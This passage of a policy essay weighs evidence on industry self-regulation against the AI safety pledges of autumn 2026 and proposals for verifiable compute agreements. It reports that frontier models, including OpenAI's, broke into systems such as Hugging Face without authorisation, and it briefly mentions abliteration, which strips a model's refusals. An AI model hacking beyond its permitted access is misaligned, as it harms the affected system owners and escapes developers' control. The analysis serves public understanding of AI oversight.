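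The favourable results are puzzling, because the chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001. Perhaps the difference is due to why companies sought certification. They choose ISO 14001 for themselves or because a customer wants it, whereas Responsible Care members needed a certificate to stay in their trade association. An audit may help a company that wants to prove it is clean but do little to change a company that has no such aim.

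The US nuclear industry had a stronger form of enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at their plants. King and Lenox recount that the institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He concluded that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but every US operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare with, and the commission was tightening its own oversight at the same time.

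Later research can also challenge favourable findings. Through its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to voluntarily reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that one study found large reductions, but a later one argued that the effect vanished after allowing for changes over time.

King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of compliance. The later certification studies suggest that checks are not enough if they examine a company's procedures but not its results.

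### How far this applies to AI

These studies suggest that an AI code may not improve conduct even if respected companies sign it. King and Lenox argue that an unverified code acts as a "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless members look alike. AI safety frameworks could have the same effect.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a code at about the same time, which leaves researchers with no comparison group. Most leading Western developers signed the Seoul commitments, and the few that did not sign one pledge or another differ from the signatories in many ways. Even a large effect would be hard to detect in a sample of ten or twenty companies.

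A code may still be more likely to work in an industry with few companies. A company that dominates its industry suffers much of the damage when the industry's reputation falls, so it has more reason to pay for high standards even if others don't. The nuclear industry also had few operators, but regulation limited competition between them, and AI developers have no such protection from competition.

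Measurement is a bigger obstacle. The chemical studies depended on a federal law that required every large plant to report its releases in pounds, starting two years before the code. King and Lenox warned that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". California began requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents only in 2026, too late to provide a baseline for the White House or Seoul commitments. Serious AI incidents may also be too rare to analyse, whereas the research on chemical accidents drew on 304 over 14 years.

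In the Global Compact study, members' strengths rose while their costly problems got no better. The policies and disclosures that earned companies points for the White House commitments resemble those strengths. A developer's published framework may be more demanding than a recycling programme, but a rising disclosure score would not be enough to show that its models had become safer.

Audits of AI models would also go out of date quickly, because developers replace their leading models within months. A chemical plant may run for decades, so a three-year certificate still describes roughly the same plant when it expires. An audit of an AI company's management procedures would stay current for longer, but audits of that kind had no measurable effect on chemical companies. Testing every new model would be closer to measuring emissions, provided that the tests captured the dangers that matter.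 Even then, a company whose incidents rose after it signed a code might have become more careless, or might have released a more capable model to more people. King and Lenox could adjust for the size of a plant, but there is no agreed way to make the same adjustment for an AI model.

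## The international texts of autumn 2026

In 2026 frontier models broke into computer systems without authorisation. In the best-known case OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Duball traces the latest push for safety measures to that incident. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls the events of those months the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Four high-profile texts followed between September and December. Governments signed the Call for Control, companies signed the White House accord, both signed the Paris Call, and nobody appears to have signed the Dumfries House Principles.

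### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the Call for Control, which appeared two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The list of supporters that Stubb published has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because it includes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and both Stubb and Finland's prime minister. The usual figure of 21, which Stanciuc reported the next day, may count Finland twice or include a country that joined overnight.

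The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. No leading American or Chinese developer is headquartered in a country that signed.

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

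Mandatory testing is the firmest of these requests, but the leaders addressed it to companies. Several companies already require their own staff to carry out testing, but only a legislature or regulator can require it of a company that would rather skip it, and the leaders did not promise to introduce such a law. The international institution is a more ambitious idea, but the wording is weaker, since a government can explore an idea for years without acting on it. The leaders also did not say which thresholds they meant.

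The Call has no deadline, follow-up meeting or secretariat, so there is nothing to check. The signatories have one way to put pressure on foreign developers, which is to make independent evaluation a condition of selling AI in their markets. The European Union already does something like this through the AI Act. If Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa had announced they would do the same, developers would have had to respond, but the leaders did not threaten to do so.

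### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. It is unclear who wrote the text.

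Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to four voluntary steps. Their account, Duball's, and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, together suggest that each company is to:

1. set up "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
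2. create an internal safety team with enough authority to oversee those controls;
3. hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
4. form a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. OpenAI's foundation, for example, already had a safety committee that could stop a release.

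The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Among its supporters, Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord only "a start", but Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as the end of the job, according to Basu. Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology. The accord's sentence about codification commits nobody to anything, but it will help a legislator who wants to argue that the companies have accepted the principle. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

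Trump said after the meeting that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. A White House task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. LaCasse names Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the task force's chair. Clayton is probably the overseer Trump had in mind. Two senators have already written to him asking for security standards for autonomous AI agents.

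The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord itself "nonbinding", which seems more accurate. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) covered the deadlines on 6 December. As of that date, no company appears to have announced its auditor or the members of a new board committee.

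The deadlines still make the accord easier to test than most of its predecessors, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. If such a definite promise proved false, consumer or securities law might also apply.

The accord's design resembles the financial reporting rules that the United States adopted in 2002. Under those rules, listed companies keep internal controls over their accounts, large ones pay an outside auditor to test those controls, and independent directors review the results. But financial auditors apply detailed standards that the company did not write, and a public board inspects the auditors. Frontier AI has no accepted auditing standards and no body that inspects auditors. Under the accord's timetable, companies also hire their auditors a month before the controls are due.

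Under Responsible Care, auditors certified chemical companies' management systems without any measurable effect on emissions or accidents. An AI auditor who checks only that a company has a monitoring team could repeat that result. An auditor who counts how often the company's models entered systems without permission, and how often the monitors noticed, would learn much more. It is unclear from the published accounts of the accord which kind of audit the companies will buy, or whether the public will see the findings.

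Critics objected to the whole approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump answered that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to police easily. That complexity is a reason to want expert inspectors, but it hardly supports leaving the policing to companies that compete with one another. Huang maintained that safety and innovation do not conflict. If he is right, the companies should find the accord easy to keep, and keeping it would be weak evidence that it constrained them.

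### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. About 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including Amodei, Sam Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

Official and press lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society groups, including SaferAI, which scored the safety frameworks, and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the civil society groups and one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

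The most likely explanation is that three governments joined within hours, bringing the number of countries from six to nine. Canada's page says that the list was still open and being updated. Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, which is on only one list, may have withdrawn, or a Dutch official may have left it out by mistake. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted Sakana AI on the evening of 10 November, but also gave the old figure of six countries.

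The wording differs too. In the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits "verification". It also lists fewer countries, so the word was probably a late addition. None of the commitments that follow creates a way to verify anything.

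Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not sign the Paris Call. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the Paris Call. Fifteen of the 20 countries on the Finnish list for the Call for Control, including Germany and Spain, did not join it. France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had stayed out of the Call for Control in September, did sign in Paris.

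### What the Paris Call commits them to

The Paris Call is the most detailed of the four texts. The table lists its main provisions, roughly from firm to weak.

| Subject | Who | Operative words | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to shut models down | developers | "commit to implement" | only operations "within their control" |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | developers | "commit to disclose" | no format or deadline |
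| Channels for whistleblowers | governments | "commit to offer" | no deadline |
| Results of evaluations | all | "agree to publish" | only "non-sensitive findings" |
| Safety standards | all | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Common framework for evaluation | all | "committed to establishing" | no deadline |
| Governance with independent oversight | developers | "committed to working on" | no deadline |
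| Evaluation by outsiders | developers | commit to "support" | "where appropriate", and in line with existing practices |
| Monitoring, red-teaming and protection of internal researchers | developers | "recognize the importance" | no action required |
| Liability for large-scale damage | governments | "recognize the need" | no action required |
| Sharing reports of incidents | all | "recognize the value" | no action required |
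| Removal of safeguards | developers | "acknowledge the risk" | no action required |

The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is the firmest. It explicitly covers training and internal use, which matters because a model can do damage before its release. Earlier pledges concentrated on what companies did before releasing a model to the public. But developers promised only to have the mechanism. They did not specify the conditions under which they would use it, which was the purpose of the Seoul thresholds. The Paris signatories praised the Seoul commitments but added no threshold of their own.

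The limit to operations "within their control" is unavoidable for open-weight models, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish such models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Their participation may also explain why the clause on removing safeguards is so mild. The clause mentions abliteration, which alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests, but developers only "acknowledge" the risk and stress the benefits of open-weight development.

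The effect of the clause on safety standards, which sounds the strictest, depends on where a company operates. In the EU it adds little, because the AI Act already requires developers to comply. The United States has no federal safety standard for frontier models. However, the clause covers standards that a national authority has "recognized", so if the US government endorsed a voluntary testing standard, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would arguably have promised to follow it. This is one of the few ways the Paris Call could become more demanding without renegotiation.

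The commitment to outside evaluation is the most heavily qualified. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". It is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break this promise. A company that has never let outsiders test its models could say that refusing them is consistent with its existing practice, and companies that already invite evaluators can carry on as before.

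The provision on incident reporting is weaker than its heading. In the heading, the signatories say that they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but below it they only see value in strengthening existing arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a stricter duty at home than the one they accepted in Paris. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the incident that prompted the year's safety push, both signed the text, although it would not have required either company to warn anyone.

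The promise to set up secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers is firmer, and it is easy to check whether governments have kept it. OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed warnings from their own staff, and such a channel would give employees in that position somewhere else to report their concerns. Most of the governments that made the promise, however, have few employees of the leading developers within their borders. The main exception is the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

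The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc observed that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms fit the text. Macron had announced that everyone had committed to evaluating the most advanced models better, independently and in public, to sharing alerts about serious incidents, and to making developers responsible. But Google, Meta and the US government did not join, and the text does not require independent evaluation of any particular model. A fairer defence would be that the text sets an agenda, since it identifies a common framework, a standard format for results and a public repository of tests that the signatories could build, although it sets no date for building them.

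### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. They included Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, then worked out ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December.

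News reports disagree about whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the guidelines were "developed with" companies. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that there is no list of signatories.

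Judging by the publisher's announcement, the companies helped draft the principles but did not commit to them. The Ditchley Foundation describes people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies as participants who contributed to developing the principles, but it does not say that any company signed or adopted them. The announcement's nearest thing to a company endorsement is a statement by George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, that "we welcome" the principles. Hassabis called them an important contribution to the global debate.

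The difference matters if a company later ignores the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues that campaigners and journalists will be able to quote the principles back at companies that have put their names to them. A company that only sent someone to the talks can reply that it promised nothing. Critics might do better to quote Osborne, because he is an executive at a developer and said in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement that developers must set their pace according to safety and keep people in control.

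Several of the principles would fit in almost any text on AI since 2017, such as that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design and should serve people and the environment. Others are closer to advocacy for the industry. The first calls AI "an essential engine of human progress", and two more describe how AI can improve work and education. On frontier models, the principles call prudence "common sense". According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), they also say that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

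The text is most specific in the "practical implications" attached to each principle. According to a Politico report that Thesis9 relays, one of these is that anyone affected by the gravest AI-assisted decisions in health, justice, education or security should have a person to appeal to. This is the firmest provision in the text. An outsider could check it by asking a hospital or court whether such an appeal exists, although no one is responsible for checking any of the principles. The provision mostly concerns organisations that use AI, and it would not affect how a frontier developer trains or tests a model.

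Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The drafters had not claimed to solve that problem. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the text "the beginning not the end", and the King said it could never be the final word. Hassabis argued that the initiative was valuable because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. That defence would be stronger if regulation were already in place. The OECD and UNESCO had published similar values years earlier, and developers have had difficulty applying them.

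The principles may matter more as preparation for diplomacy. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the launch. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement that leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Burnham has reportedly said that waiting until the summit would be too slow.

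### Red lines and the Pro-Human Declaration

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has a much earlier deadline, the end of 2026. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by then on what AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". CeSIA launched it in September 2025 with the policy organisation The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and a few senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed as individuals.

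The organisers left the choice of red lines to governments but gave examples. Some concern uses, such as letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission or helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. One would prohibit any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call is similar, but companies made it voluntarily and nobody enforces it.

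The case for red lines is that states can agree on a few prohibitions without first agreeing on how to regulate everything else. A prohibition is also harder to dilute than a duty to take "appropriate" care. But some prohibitions attract support because they rule out little that anyone intends to do, or because governments interpret them loosely. China, for example, endorsed UNESCO's recommendation against mass surveillance. A red line against dangerous capabilities also needs an agreed test, which companies have found hard to define in their own frameworks.

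The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The autumn's nearest equivalent is the Call for Control's suggestion that UN members explore creating an institution to respond when models cross thresholds. Even if Burnham's plan succeeds, it would produce an agreement almost a year late.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is aimed more at voters and lawmakers than at diplomats. Like the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, it calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. It also calls for AI companies to be legally liable for harm. The organisations behind it, which rarely campaign together, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

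The members of such a coalition do not build frontier models, so they cannot change a developer's conduct by signing, but they can put pressure on people who have power over developers. Unions can bargain over how employers use AI, and churches and unions can mobilise voters. One endorser, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack with a law firm. The suit relies partly on California's law against unauthorised access to computers. The declaration did not create that claim, but a successful suit would have real consequences for a developer, which none of the autumn texts has yet had.

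Some proposals for binding rules now come from inside the technology industry. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress to act immediately and proposed a separate AI regulator to enforce rules on major developers. He wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but that with AI "my feelings are different". A national regulator could enforce the steps in the White House accord against American companies, but not against foreign competitors.

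### Designs for a verifiable agreement

Leading developers support a pause only if everyone can verify that the others have stopped. None of the autumn texts would make that possible. Several researchers have worked out how an agreement might do so, and most start with computing power. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Those buildings are much easier to find than a file of model weights.

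Yonadav Shavit described one scheme in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots on a sample of chips matched the records. If a developer had secretly trained a larger model, some of its chips would hold snapshots it could not explain. Governments would also have to track sales of advanced chips, because a developer with a hidden supply could avoid the inspections.

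In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six largely independent methods for verifying compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The overlap is deliberate, so that a state that suspected its rival of tampering with the chips would still have other evidence. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that much of the technology still had to be built and tested against determined cheating.

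The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, has gone further and drafted a treaty. Under its 2025 proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in registered facilities open to monitoring. The draft also restricts research that could make powerful AI possible with less computation, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make the limit useless.

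This is the opposite extreme from the Dumfries House Principles. The limits are precise, inspectors could check them, and following them would end frontier development as companies now practise it. Few governments would accept that unless they already shared the institute's view of the danger. The restrictions on research would also be hard to reconcile with academic freedom, and harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because people can develop ideas without a data centre.

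A narrower agreement might be more realistic. States could require developers to declare large training runs and let outsiders test the resulting models before anyone used them, with inspections to detect undeclared runs. This would do much of what the Call for Control asked for without banning frontier models. Its main technical weakness is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. A developer could declare every training run and still release a dangerous model if the tests missed the danger.

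Any of these designs would need the United States and China to take part. The two countries made a modest beginning in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But a few days later, on the day he signed the White House accord, Trump explained why he had not wanted to go further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."
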